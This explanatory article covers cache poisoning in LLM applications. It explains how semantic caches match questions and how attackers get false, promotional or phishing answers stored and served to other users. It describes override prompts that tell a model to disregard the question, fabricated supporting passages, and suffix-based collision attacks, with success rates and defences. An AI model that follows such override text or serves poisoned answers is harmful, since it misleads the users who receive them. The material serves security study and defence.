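# Cache poisoning in LLM applications and the defences against it

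## How LLM applications cache answers and what poisoning means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Many applications built on LLMs, such as chatbots, search assistants, coding tools and software agents, keep a response cache, which stores past questions and the model's answers. When a later user asks the same question or a very similar one, the application returns the stored answer instead of running the model again. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false or harmful answer stored under a question that other people are likely to ask, and the application then gives it to them as an ordinary reply.

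### Why applications store answers

Every request to a model costs money and keeps the user waiting. AWS's developer walkthrough *Implementing a semantic cache with ElastiCache for Valkey* lists 500 to 6,000 milliseconds for a model call and microseconds for a cache lookup. AWS also ran 63,796 chatbot questions and their paraphrases through a cache that started empty. According to its *Impact and benchmarks*, a day of this traffic cost $49.50 without a cache, and the average reply took 4.35 seconds. A cache that accepted fairly loose matches answered 87.6% of the questions, which cut the cost to $7.60 and the average reply time to 0.60 seconds.

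That is a favorable case, because the test set deliberately included paraphrases. *Continuous Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) cites earlier work in which more than 30% of LLM queries were similar in meaning. On its database blog, AWS gives the example of an assistant that receives 100,000 questions a day and finds a stored answer for a quarter of them. The cache cuts the daily bill of $945 by up to 23%.

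Most of the saving from caching depends on sharing answers between users. As Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, a single user seldom asks similar questions repeatedly, so a cache limited to each person's own past answers would rarely contain a match.

### One request from start to finish

Wu, Wang and colleagues illustrate caching with a question about NDSS, the computer-security conference where they presented their work. A user asks where NDSS 2026 will be held. The application converts the question into a key, a compact value that it can compare with the keys already in the store, and looks for a match. It finds none (a miss), so it sends the question to the model, which replies that the conference will take place in San Diego. The application saves the key and the answer together as a new cache entry. When a second user asks where NDSS 2026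 is taking place, the application finds a match (a hit) and returns the San Diego answer without calling the model.

AWS's walkthrough shows the whole cycle in a short program. The search function fetches the three nearest entries and keeps the one with the best score. If that score is at least 0.8, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it calls the model, stores the reply and returns it. Two omissions in this tutorial code matter for poisoning. It stores every reply without inspecting it, and it checks only the score before returning a stored answer to the next user.

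### Exact-match, semantic and prefix caches

Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, write the key step of any LLM cache as

*k* = *H*(*S*(*d*, *m*), *id*)

Here *S* turns the input *d* and its metadata *m* into a fixed sequence, and *H* turns that sequence into the key *k*. The optional label *id* identifies a namespace, the part of a cache that belongs to one user, tenant or application. The lookup compares *k* with the stored keys and fetches the value for the matching key. Caches differ in how they derive the key, what they keep as the value and what counts as a match.

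| Type | Key | Value | Matching rule | Model runs on a hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match response cache | The request text, or a hash of it | A complete answer | Keys are identical | No |
| Semantic cache | An embedding of the question | A complete answer | Similarity reaches a threshold | No |
| Prefix cache | The opening tokens of the prompt, usually hashed in blocks | The model's intermediate computations for those tokens | Openings are identical | Yes |

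A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Apache APISIX's *ai-cache*, a plugin for an open-source gateway that sits between applications and model providers, uses a SHA-256 hash of the prompt as its exact-match key. Changing one character of the prompt changes the hash, so a reworded prompt doesn't match the stored one. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* gives three wordings of one question about setting up a company VPN. An exact-match cache calls the model three times for these, while a semantic cache calls it once.

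The APISIX plugin can run both layers, checking the exact one first and the semantic one after a miss. In an example from its documentation, "What is Apache APISIX?" and "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" have different hashes but a similarity of 0.9487, which is a hit because the example sets the threshold to 0.92. The pair would miss at the plugin's default of 0.95.

A prefix cache works in the software that runs the model. The model processes a prompt as tokens, which are fragments of words, and computes internal values for each one. If two prompts open with the same tokens, the values for that opening are the same. In an example from Wu, Ying and colleagues, one prompt tells the model that it is a helpful code assistant and another that it is a helpful translation assistant. The second request reuses the values for the shared opening and computes the rest. OpenAI and Google's Gemini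 switch prefix caching on by default.

A prefix cache never passes one user's reply to another, because the model generates a fresh answer each time. Attackers can still target it by making different prompts collide on one key, which corrupts the computation behind the answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid, the semantic KV cache, which stores the intermediate values of this computation but looks them up by meaning.

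### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the threshold

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. The models that produce embeddings place texts of similar meaning close together. AWS's walkthrough uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. To compare two vectors *a* and *b*, semantic caches usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A stored question matches a new one when this score is at or above the similarity threshold, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues write as τ.

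Two dimensions are enough to show how this behaves. Suppose a stored question has the embedding (3, 4) and the threshold is 0.8.

- A new question at (4, 3) gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 on top and 5×5 = 25 below. The similarity is 0.96, a hit.
- A question at (1, 0) gives 3/5 = 0.6, a miss.
- A question at (0, 1) gives 4/5 = 0.8, exactly the threshold, so it is a hit.

The two hits, (4, 3) and (0, 1), have a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so neither would match the other, but both receive the same stored answer because the entry lies between them. One entry covers every question within about 37 degrees on either side, so whoever creates it doesn't need to predict the exact words that later users will type.

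Providers recommend different similarity thresholds. Alibaba Cloud's *Cache*, a manual page for its AI gateway, recommends 0.8 to 0.9. Microsoft's Azure API gateway uses a reversed scale, on which lower scores are stricter. Its documentation suggests starting around 0.05 and warns that a threshold above 0.2 may cause mismatches. Embedding models also differ in the scores they give the same pair of texts, so a threshold means little unless the reader knows which model and scale it applies to.

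### One scoring model or two

GPTCache, the open-source library that introduced semantic caching, matches exact keys in its basic set-up, but GPTCache's *How to better configure your cache* (2023) presents similarity matching as an option. Similarity matching can have two stages. In the configuration that Wu, Wang and colleagues studied, the first stage embeds the new question and shortlists the five stored questions with the highest cosine similarity. The second stage compares each candidate with the new question using SBERT, a separate model that is slower but more accurate. If the best candidate scores at least 0.8, the user gets its answer. GPTCache's documentation lists eight evaluators for the second stage, from plain vector distance ("simple, fast, but not very accurate") to an SBERT model that it rates the best found so far.

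The semantic caches of AWS, Azure and Alibaba are simpler than GPTCache. They also draw up a shortlist, but then pick the question that scored highest under the same embedding model. An attacker's question therefore has to score well under two models to be matched in GPTCache, but under only one in the cloud caches. Both designs compare the new question only with stored questions and don't check the stored answer.

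### When a hit is valid

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define cache-hit validity, which this comparison does not check. A hit is valid if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question, including any facts, constraints and instructions the question contains. Suppose a stored question and a new one both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the stored answer is the Matterhorn. The questions are as similar as they can be, but the hit is invalid because the tallest mountain is Mont Blanc.

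For a stored key *k*, *A<sub>k</sub>* is the set of questions that pass the similarity threshold, and *V<sub>k</sub>* is the set of questions that the stored answer fits. In an ideal cache the two sets are identical, but in practice they only partly overlap. Changing the threshold cannot always make them match. If an unsuitable question scores higher than a suitable one, every threshold that admits the suitable question also admits the unsuitable one. This happens easily because adding one constraint to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

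Invalid hits occur even without an attacker. In an example from Alibaba's documentation, the similarity threshold is 0.85. "Can my package be delivered today?" scores 0.86 against "When will my package arrive?", so it receives the answer stored for that question. The sample answer, delivery before 3 p.m. the next day, is true of only one customer's package. Invalid hits are a bigger problem in conversations, because the right reply depends on earlier messages. In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding similarity predicts whether a stored reply is acceptable in a multi-turn conversation. It reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.74 on five workloads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

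In AWS's benchmark, raising the matching threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 cut the cache hit rate from 87.6% to 23.5%, but the accuracy of the stored answers rose only from 91.8% to 92.1%. An operator who tightens the threshold to improve accuracy may therefore lose most of the cache's savings for little improvement. Some of the remaining errors may be the model's own mistakes, which no matching rule could catch.

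### Poisoning and the usual attacker

Poisoning means producing invalid hits on purpose. The attacker picks a target query, which is an ordinary question whose answer they want to replace, and gets a poisoned entry into the cache. A poisoned entry contains an answer the attacker chose and can be served to other users. Wu, Wang and colleagues list several uses, including false medical advice for a parent who asks about giving a child aspirin, advertising for an obscure brand, and links to phishing sites. In their conference example, the poisoned cache returns an answer saying that NDSS will be held in "Wakanda". An attacker can also store a refusal, so that people who ask for help planning a trip don't get any.

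Researchers usually assume the attacker is a registered user with no special access, who can send queries and see the replies, perhaps from several accounts. The attacker cannot write to the cache directly, alter the model or observe other people's traffic. They do not need write access, because the application saves the reply after every cache miss, no matter who asked. They have to find a question that gets the desired answer from the model and whose key is close enough to the target query's key. They can then send the target query to check that it returns the bad answer.

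The attack targets questions rather than particular people. It is hard to guess what one person will ask, but lists of trending searches are public, and many people ask nearly the same question after a big news event.

Papers use the same labels for different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Wu, Wang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model or the threshold, and "white-box" for one who knows the cache's models and settings but has no access to the LLM. *LaCache* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that even a black-box attacker has the embedding model, and reserves "white-box" for one who can also access the LLM's internals. A success rate reported "in the black-box setting" may therefore be for an attacker with or without the embedding model.

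Zhang, Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the embedding model, which is a harder test for a defence. They also assume that the LLM correctly answers any plain rewording of the target query. This excludes attacks that only cache a mistake the model already makes.

Switching the cache off would end the attack at once, as *LaCache* observes, and would forfeit all the savings with it.

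### Related attacks and older caches

In prompt injection within a single session, an attacker's text overrides the application's instructions. The damage stays in that session unless a shared cache serves the reply to someone else. Poisoned retrieval documents are false texts in a collection that the application searches for source material. The model processes these texts before it answers, whereas a semantic cache returns the stored answer directly. Timing attacks use the speed of a cache hit to work out what other users have asked. This exposes prompts but doesn't change the answers.

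Cache poisoning is much older than language models. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into network addresses, and its servers cache the translations. An attacker who inserts a false record into such a cache sends everyone who relies on that record to the wrong machine. Web caches keep copies of pages, so a malicious copy reaches every later visitor who requests that page. Wu, Wang and colleagues trace both problems to missing access control and verification, and they find the same gaps in semantic caches. DNS and web caches look up an exact name or address, but a semantic cache can return an attacker's entry that is only close to the question.

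## Storing a harmful answer under an ordinary question

To poison a semantic cache, an attacker has to ask a question that leads the model to give the attacker's answer but whose embedding stays close to that of the target query. These aims conflict because the words that steer the model towards the answer also move the embedding away from the target query.

Wu, Wang and colleagues, who gave the first detailed demonstration of the attack in February 2026, list four requirements:

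1. The model has to produce the answer that the attacker chose.
2. The attacker's query has to be similar enough to the target query to match it.
3. The poisoned entry has to get past other users' entries on the same subject, which can block its insertion or outrank it.
4. The entry has to stay in the cache, which keeps deleting old entries.

The first two conditions determine whether a poisoned entry exists at all. The last two depend on how the cache expires and deletes entries, and an attacker can often meet them by waiting or resending the same query.

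### The answers an attacker would store

Wu, Wang and colleagues sort the possible harms into five groups: misinformation (such as the aspirin advice), advertising, reputational damage, malicious content (such as phishing links) and false refusals. For reputational damage, they imagine someone asking what people think of a public figure and receiving a stored insult.

Semantic caches are also used outside chat. Software agents cache the actions that a request triggers, coding tools cache programs, and some applications cache the database commands that a model writes from plain-language questions. The team points out that a poisoned entry could make an agent call the wrong service, put a hidden flaw in someone's code, or produce a database command that leaks or alters records. They tested only chat answers and images, reasoning that the cache works the same way whatever it stores.

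### Making the model give the chosen answer

In most prompt injection attacks, the attacker controls only part of what the model reads, such as text hidden in a web page that an assistant will summarise. The developer's instructions and the user's question make up the rest of the prompt. The hidden text has to override them, so it tends to contain recognisable commands that filters can look for.

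A cache poisoner is the user and writes the whole question, so they can ask for the answer they want without having to override anyone else's request. People legitimately ask chatbots to describe a product or to answer from a pasted passage, and models comply. The reply is harmless to the person who requested it but becomes harmful when the cache gives it to someone who asked only the ordinary question. Deployed applications often put their own system prompt before the user's text, and Wu, Wang and colleagues do not report how much this would hinder the attack.

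They tested three ways of constructing the query:

- **Direct instruction.** The query asks the model, in a few plain words, to present or mention the attacker's content. The paper calls this zero-shot prompting.
- **Supporting background.** The query includes an invented passage that states the false answer as fact, and asks the model to rely on it. The paper calls this in-context learning. The team had an LLM write the passages, each 50 to 100 words long, in the style of an encyclopedia.
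- **Override.** The query tells the model to disregard the question and output the attacker's text. This is the usual form of prompt injection.

Only the override looks like a known attack, and existing prompt filters caught it far more often than the other two. The team chose the override's wording by testing three templates on GPT-4. The best made the model output exactly the intended text 95% of the time, while the other two templates, which relied on control characters, did so 78% and 68% of the time.

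The attacker needs one particular answer, not just any bad one. A specific answer serves the attacker's purpose and is easy to recognise when the attacker sends the target query to check whether the poisoning worked. The model doesn't always give the intended answer. In one failed attempt, the target was a trivia question about a US Navy unit whose name includes a marine mammal. The attacker's query supplied background for a false answer, but the model replied that it could not identify any such name.

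For the tests, an LLM wrote a false answer to each question. The team told it to keep the answers plausible and brief, preferably one to three words and never more than ten. One example was Lyon as the capital of France. Short answers suit the attacker because they need little steering text.

### Keeping the query close to the target

Each attack query has two parts:

*Q*<sub>adv</sub> = *T* ⊕ *P*

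*P* is the text that steers the model, *T* is the text that keeps the query similar to the target, and ⊕ joins them. An attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model can use a copy of the target query as *T*, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself under any embedding model.

A simplified example shows how much the steering text *P* can weaken the match. Suppose a text's embedding were just the sum of contributions from its parts, although real embedding models are more complicated. Let the target query contribute (4, 0) and the steering text, which is about something else, contribute (0, 3). The whole query is then at (4, 3), and its cosine similarity to the target is 4/5 = 0.8, which just meets a threshold of 0.8. Halving the amount of steering text raises the similarity to 0.94, and doubling it lowers the similarity to 0.55.

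Wu, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 500 questions from each of three public collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (questions that people typed into Bing). In GPTCache, queries that began with a copy of the target had an average similarity of 0.87 to it. Supporting background, the longest of the three constructions, usually scored lowest. On the SQuAD questions it averaged 0.77 under GPTCache's second scoring model, below the library's threshold of 0.8. The added text had little effect on scores from Azure's embedding model, where the background construction still averaged 0.93.

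An attacker who can run copies of the cache's models can search for a *T* that scores higher than the copied question. This raised the average in GPTCache to 0.94, although the resulting text is often gibberish. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used a similar search and reached an average hit rate above 86%.

### Success rates on GPTCache and three clouds

Wu, Wang and colleagues then ran the whole attack 500 times for each combination of platform and construction. For each run, they randomly drew a target query, along with 1,000 other queries to fill the cache, from the three collections combined. An attempt succeeded if the returned answer had the same meaning as the attacker's false answer. An LLM judged this, and it agreed with human checkers on 148 of 150 sampled cases.

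The team used each platform's default or recommended settings where it could find them. The threshold was 0.75 for AWS and 0.8 for Azure and GPTCache. Alibaba specifies no default threshold, so the team chose 0.8. Alibaba deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, and the team applied the same limit to AWS and Azure, which recommend setting an expiry time but don't specify how long. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the answers for GPTCache and AWS, GPT-4.1 for Azure, and Qwen-Plus for Alibaba.

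Each cell in the table below gives the average similarity between the attack query and the target across the three collections, followed by the success rate as a percentage. For GPTCache, the first number is the score from the second model.

| Platform | Threshold | Direct instruction | Supporting background | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0.75 | 0.86, 79% | 0.80, 76% | 0.87, 87% |
| Alibaba | 0.80 | 0.90, 92% | 0.86, 77% | 0.90, 93% |
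| Azure | 0.80 | 0.93, 85% | 0.93, 90% | 0.91, 91% |
| GPTCache, copied question | 0.80 | 0.90, 84% | 0.81, 78% | 0.91, 94% |
| GPTCache, optimised text | 0.80 | 0.94, 86% | 0.93, 87% | 0.96, 98% |

The attack's average success rate across the three constructions was 81% on AWS, 87% on Alibaba and 89% on Azure, though the paper's introduction gives 82% for AWS. On GPTCache, the average was 85% with a copied question and 90% with optimised text, so knowing the cache's models added only five percentage points.

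Similarity explains part of the pattern. Supporting background did worst on AWS, on Alibaba and in the copied-question test on GPTCache, where it moved the query furthest from the target. On Azure, however, direct instructions averaged a similarity of 0.93, well above the threshold, yet failed 15% of the time. Those failures probably came from the model's answers or from competing entries, but the paper gives only examples of each type of failure, not counts.

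The team ran the cloud tests on its own application on each platform and simulated other users by sending questions from the same collections, so no other customers were affected. The providers' matching rules did accept the poisoned entries, but real traffic could make the attack harder. Each run targeted a random question in a cache full of other random questions. An attacker would want to target a popular question, which may already have genuine answers in the cache, and the team found that the attack succeeded less often when cached queries closely resembled the target. The team also concedes that heavy traffic can quickly push a poisoned entry out of the cache, but argues that even occasional hits add up when many people ask the same thing.

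The researchers reported the problem to all three providers before publishing. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure acknowledged the report and were still investigating. The paper doesn't describe any attack on a live service, and neither does Wu, Ying and colleagues' study of cache attacks, which used only local test servers.

The same attack works when GPTCache stores images. An image model has no question to disregard, so the attack used only direct instructions to include a Nike logo in the scene. It succeeded 78% of the time with a copied description and 84% with optimised text. People judged the results because no automatic comparison was available.

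### How many wordings one entry catches

To test how many differently worded questions would receive a poisoned answer, Wu, Wang and colleagues took 20 target queries and had Qwen-Plus write 20 similar questions for each. When the attacker had copied the target query word for word, GPTCache returned the poisoned answer for an average of 95.7% of these paraphrases.

With optimised text, the figure was only 70.0%. The search had tuned the query to one exact wording, which the paper suggests made it a worse match for others. The attacker with more knowledge succeeded slightly more often against the exact question but less often when it was phrased differently. The sample was small, and an LLM's paraphrases may vary less than real users' questions, so 95.7% could be too high.

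### Repeating the attack with other models

Two later papers that propose defences repeated the three constructions on undefended caches with other models and got very different results. In the table, each figure for *LaCache* is the share of queries that drew the intended answer multiplied by the share of those that matched the target.

| Construction | Wu, Wang and colleagues: GPTCache, threshold 0.80 | *LaCache*: BGE embeddings, threshold 0.80 | Zhang, Yao and colleagues: e5 embeddings, threshold 0.90 |
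|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 84% | 6% | 51.7% |
| Supporting background | 78% | 3% | 89.8% |
| Override | 94% | 8% | 99.2% |

Both requirements were hard to meet in the *LaCache* tests. The answering model, Qwen3.6, gave the intended answer to 76% of the override queries but to only about a third of those using direct instructions or supporting background. Of the queries that got the intended answer, 9–17% were similar enough to match the target. An optimised opening raised that share to 91–97%, and raised overall success to 30% for direct instructions, 22% for supporting background and 69% for overrides.

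The length of the false answers probably explains much of the gap. Wu, Wang and colleagues used answers of a few words. *LaCache* used an LLM to write each answer to fit one of the five kinds of harm, and the paper's examples are full sentences. A longer answer needs more steering text, which moves the embedding further. Neither paper varied only the length, so this explanation is untested.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues used the highest threshold, 0.90, and the attack still succeeded 80.2% of the time overall, with the later user asking a paraphrase rather than the exact target query. Their false answers were short, and their embedding model, e5, tends to give high similarity scores. *LaCache* reports that letting through all 500 of its genuine paraphrases required a threshold of 0.888 on e5, compared with 0.617 on MiniLM, another common model. A threshold of 0.90 on e5 is therefore only slightly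 stricter than one that lets every paraphrase through.

They also built a new set of 800 attack queries, each within 10% of the length of a typical genuine question. Some added a brief directive at the end, and others worked it into the question itself. Only 30.0% of the queries succeeded, although 96.4% passed the similarity threshold. Most failures therefore occurred because the model didn't give the false answer. Queries that merged the question and the directive into a single clause had the lowest success rate, at 17.3%. Making a query look like a normal question leaves little room to change the answer.

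### Covering a whole topic

In all of these attacks, the attacker starts with a specific target query. Wu, Ying and colleagues studied an attacker who knows only the topic. In their attack, which they call semantic fuzzy poisoning, the attacker generates many questions on the topic, adds a steering text to each, and submits them all. The attack works if a customer's question is close enough to any one of them.

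Their test case was a customer-service assistant for a subscription company. The attacker wanted the assistant to mention a competitor, Fantastic Music, to customers who asked to cancel. The researchers took genuine cancellation requests from a public customer-support dataset and set 100 aside to stand in for later customers. An LLM wrote new requests with the same intent, and the researchers appended the attacker's text to each one. They loaded these into GPTCache at its default threshold of 0.8 and then sent the 100 requests.

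On average, 66% of the customer requests matched a poisoned entry. The rate peaked at 72% once the cache held more than 500 poisoned entries, though the paper's introduction gives the rate as 75%. Generating 500 attack queries with a small open model cost about $0.75.

These rates are not comparable with those of Wu, Wang and colleagues. They count matches, and a match delivers harm only if the stored answer is harmful. They also come from requests that the attacker had never seen, which is a harder test. But the test was easier in another way, because the researchers filled the cache with either genuine or poisoned requests and compared the two. Genuine requests generally matched more often. A working cache would hold both kinds, and some customers would presumably get a genuine entry instead of a poisoned one.

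### When retrieved documents become part of the key

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents before answering and add what they find to the prompt. If the application computes the cache key after this step, the key represents the retrieved documents as well as the question.

Wu, Ying and colleagues repeated their test with such an assistant. For every question, it fetched the three most relevant of 799 past customer-service conversations and placed them in front of the question. The mean similarity between queries rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

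The likely reason is that the attacker's query and the customer's question concern the same topic, so the search tends to return the same dialogues for both. The cache then compares text that is partly shared, and the questions themselves make up a smaller part of it. In the sum-of-parts picture, take two questions with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose similarity is 0. If both receive dialogues that contribute (1, 1), their embeddings become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their similarity rises to 4/5 = 0.8.

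Retrieval made the attacker's query easier to match, but it also made the model harder to control. Of the customer requests that matched, 92% received a harmful answer. That share is lower than before, though the paper doesn't give the earlier figure. The researchers attribute the drop to the retrieved dialogues, which contain the company's genuine replies. When an attack query misses the cache, the model reads those replies along with the attacker's text and sometimes follows them.

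With retrieval, 100 attack queries worked about as well as 500 had without it, which cut the cost to $0.15. Retrieval may explain only part of the improvement, because the researchers had also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the default in the retrieval software they were imitating, and a lower threshold makes every entry easier to match.

### What a stricter threshold does to attacks

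An operator's simplest response is to raise the similarity threshold, but the two February papers disagree about whether this helps. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests on GPTCache, the success rate stayed roughly level as the threshold rose and dropped sharply only above 0.95. Wu, Ying and colleagues loaded 500 poisoned entries and tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.95. They found that the poisoned hit rate dropped sharply above 0.75, and they suggest a higher threshold as a possible mitigation.

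Much of the difference comes from the attacks. The first team's query contains the target and is tested against that same target. The second team's queries have to match 100 requests that other people worded, so they start with a smaller margin above the similarity threshold. The first team's GPTCache also made its final decision with SBERT, while the second team's used a smaller scoring model, ALBERT, so a threshold of 0.8 is not equally strict in the two experiments.

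The level curve up to 0.95 is still hard to reconcile with the first team's similarity scores. On the MS MARCO questions used for this test, the copied-question attacks averaged 0.82 with supporting background, 0.87 with direct instructions and 0.93 with overrides. A query that scores 0.87 cannot match at a threshold of 0.95, so many attempts should have failed at much lower thresholds. The paper doesn't explain this, and it says elsewhere that optimised text becomes more important at strict thresholds such as 0.9. The 0.95 figure is therefore weak evidence that thresholds don't matter.

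The embedding model also affects how many attacks a given threshold stops. Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran their length-limited attack queries through several models at a threshold of 0.90, and 99.3% of the queries passed with a model called gte, compared with 67.3% with MiniLM.

A fairer comparison is how many genuine hits an operator must give up to stop a given share of attacks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues raised the threshold on e5 until it rejected a fixed share of genuine hits, then counted how many poisoned entries it also rejected.

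| Genuine hits rejected | Poisoned entries rejected, original three constructions | Poisoned entries rejected, length-limited queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 18.5% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 43.9% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the original attack still succeeded 48.6% of the time, down from 80.2%. The success rate of the length-limited attack fell from 30.0% to 22.0%. Supporting background fell most, from 89.8% to 35.0%, as expected given that it adds the most text. Direct instructions fell least, from 51.7% to 45.7%. They add only a few words to the question, so their similarity scores overlap heavily with those of genuine paraphrases.

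## Why similarity keys can be made to collide

The attack queries described so far all contained a copy of the target query or concerned the same topic. In a January 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead took harmful prompts unrelated to the target and added text that made the cache treat the two as the same question. They argue that semantic caches are "inherently vulnerable" to such collisions because a cache that recognises paraphrases has to accept keys that are close but not identical.

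### The semantic key as a fuzzy hash

A hash function has more possible inputs than short keys, so some inputs must share a key, which is called a collision. A hash function is secure if nobody can find its collisions in practice. If attackers can find them, they may be able to impersonate a trusted company and certify malware as safe.

Secure hash functions have an avalanche effect, which means that a small change to the input changes the output completely. One formal version requires that flipping a single bit of the input flips each bit of the output with 50% probability. An attacker searching for an input with a particular hash therefore learns nothing from finding an input whose hash is close to it.

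A semantic cache can match paraphrases only if rewording a question leaves its embedding close to the original. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore describe the semantic key as a fuzzy hash, one that gives similar inputs the same or nearly the same key. They call this property locality and argue that it conflicts with collision resistance. Locality also helps an attacker search for a collision. If a change of wording raises the similarity to the target from 0.5 to 0.6, the attacker knows to keep that change and try another.

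The semantic KV cache, which looks up the model's intermediate values by meaning, has the same weakness in a different form. It divides the embedding space with randomly placed flat boundaries and records which side of each boundary a prompt falls on. Two prompts match if they are on the same side of every boundary. In two dimensions, with the axes as the boundaries, (3, 4) and (4, 3) get the same key. So does (100, 1), although its cosine similarity to (3, 4) is only 0.61.

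### A lower bound on wrong hits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues back up the argument with a lower bound on how often hits are wrong. Take one stored answer, and let *h* be the probability that an incoming question matches it. Let Pr[suits] be the probability that the answer suits an incoming question, whether or not the question matches. Then

Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − Pr[suits] / *h*

The proof takes two lines:

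Pr[hit and wrong] = *h* − Pr[hit and suits] ≥ *h* − Pr[suits]

Pr[wrong | hit] = Pr[hit and wrong] / *h* ≥ 1 − Pr[suits] / *h*

The inequality in the first line holds because only some of the questions that suit the answer also hit the cache.

Suppose the answer suits 15% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 20%. Out of 1,000 questions, 200 are hits. The answer suits at most 150 of these, so at least 50 hits (25%) are wrong.

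If the answer suits at least as many questions as the cache matches to it, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. For example, if the answer suits 25% of questions and the cache matches 20%, the bound is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. Anywhere from none to all of the hits could then be wrong, since the suitable questions might all have missed the cache.

The same reasoning covers a whole cache if "suits" refers to the stored answer that the cache would pick for each question. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured hit and error rates for ordinary questions at fixed thresholds:

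| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: hits | Chatbot prompts: errors | Search queries: hits | Search queries: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

With chatbot prompts and a threshold of 0.80, almost every question hit the cache, and the picked answers suited about 88% of them. The bound is nearly exact in this case because so few questions missed that hardly any suitable ones could be among them. At 0.99, only 36.1% of questions hit. If the stored answers still suited close to 88% of questions, the bound is far below zero, even though the cache still made errors. The bound is therefore informative for a cache that matches too freely, but not for one with a strict threshold.

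### How much of the weakness is inherent

The bound gives little support to the claim that semantic caches are inherently vulnerable. Its proof doesn't use embeddings, thresholds or attackers, so it would also hold for a cache that matched questions at random. It also allows for a perfect cache, because if the questions that hit are exactly the ones the answer suits, Pr[suits] equals *h* and the bound is zero. Finally, it describes average traffic, whereas an attacker chooses the query, so a cache could be right on 99.9% of ordinary hits and still contain collisions that an attacker can find.

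The claim has to rest on the fuzzy-hash argument, which also has a gap, because recognising similar inputs does not always allow attackers to find false matches. Property-preserving hashes, for example, let someone who holds only two short hashes test a relation between the original inputs. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (2021) describes one by Fleischhacker and Simkin that tests whether two inputs differ in fewer than a set number of positions. No attacker with realistic computing power can find a pair of inputs for which the test is wrong. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) partly extends the idea to another measure of distance, and lists ordinary straight-line distance as a possible next step.

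These hashes are possible because the number of differing positions is exactly defined, but there is no exact definition of when one answer suits two questions. Embedding similarity is only a learned approximation. Even a hash that tested the distance between embeddings perfectly would match a question with any unrelated text that the embedding model places near it. The main problem is therefore the model's errors about meaning, and locality matters mainly because it makes those errors easy to search for.

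*A Measure-Theoretic Account of Semantic Caching* (Avdimetaj, 2026) proves that wrong hits persist at every threshold if some share of the traffic consists of different questions with the maximum similarity score. The paper reports no experiments, but gives PAWS as an example. PAWS is a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs with nearly the same words, and in many of them swapping words reverses the meaning, as with "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Such pairs may score very high without reaching the maximum. A strict enough threshold would then still separate them, but it would also reject most genuine paraphrases.

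*Safety as Computation* (2026) constructs a set of queries for which a cache shared by several customers can, at any threshold below 1, return an answer derived from personal data to a customer who has no right to that data. This proves that such cases exist but does not show how common they are.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the fuzzy-hash paper, start from the premise that no matching rule can use information the embeddings have discarded. To measure how much is lost, they trained classifiers to recognise invalid hits, allowing each to reject 5% of valid ones, and tested them on the length-limited attack queries. A classifier given the embeddings of both questions caught 61.5% of the poisoned hits, while one given three measurements from the text of the stored question and answer caught 96.7%.

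Raising the similarity threshold at the same 5% penalty had caught only 24.0% of these poisoned entries. So some of the weakness comes from reducing two embeddings to a single score, and some from the embeddings themselves. Most of this weakness goes away if the cache also uses its stored text.

Errors on ordinary traffic show a similar pattern. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) found that two caches that reused answers at nearly the same rate, about 40.9%, had very different false-hit rates. The rate was 0.4% for a cache that also looks for contradictions and 9.0% for a rival set to a threshold of 0.85.

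Zhang, Liu and colleagues themselves say that giving each user a separate namespace would stop collisions between users but reduce cache hits. "Inherent" is therefore too strong a word for semantic caching in general, though it fits designs in which users share one cache and a similarity score alone decides what to return.

### How CacheAttack finds a collision

The team's automated attack, CacheAttack, starts with a prompt that makes the model produce a harmful reply and adds a suffix that moves the prompt's embedding towards the target query's. In the simplified picture where the parts of a text add up, if the target query points along (1, 0) and the harmful prompt contributes (0, 3), their similarity is 0. A suffix that contributes (4, 0) moves the whole text to (4, 3) and raises the similarity to 0.8. The earlier attacks used a copy of the question to supply the (4, 0), but CacheAttack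 uses a string of tokens that need not contain the question.

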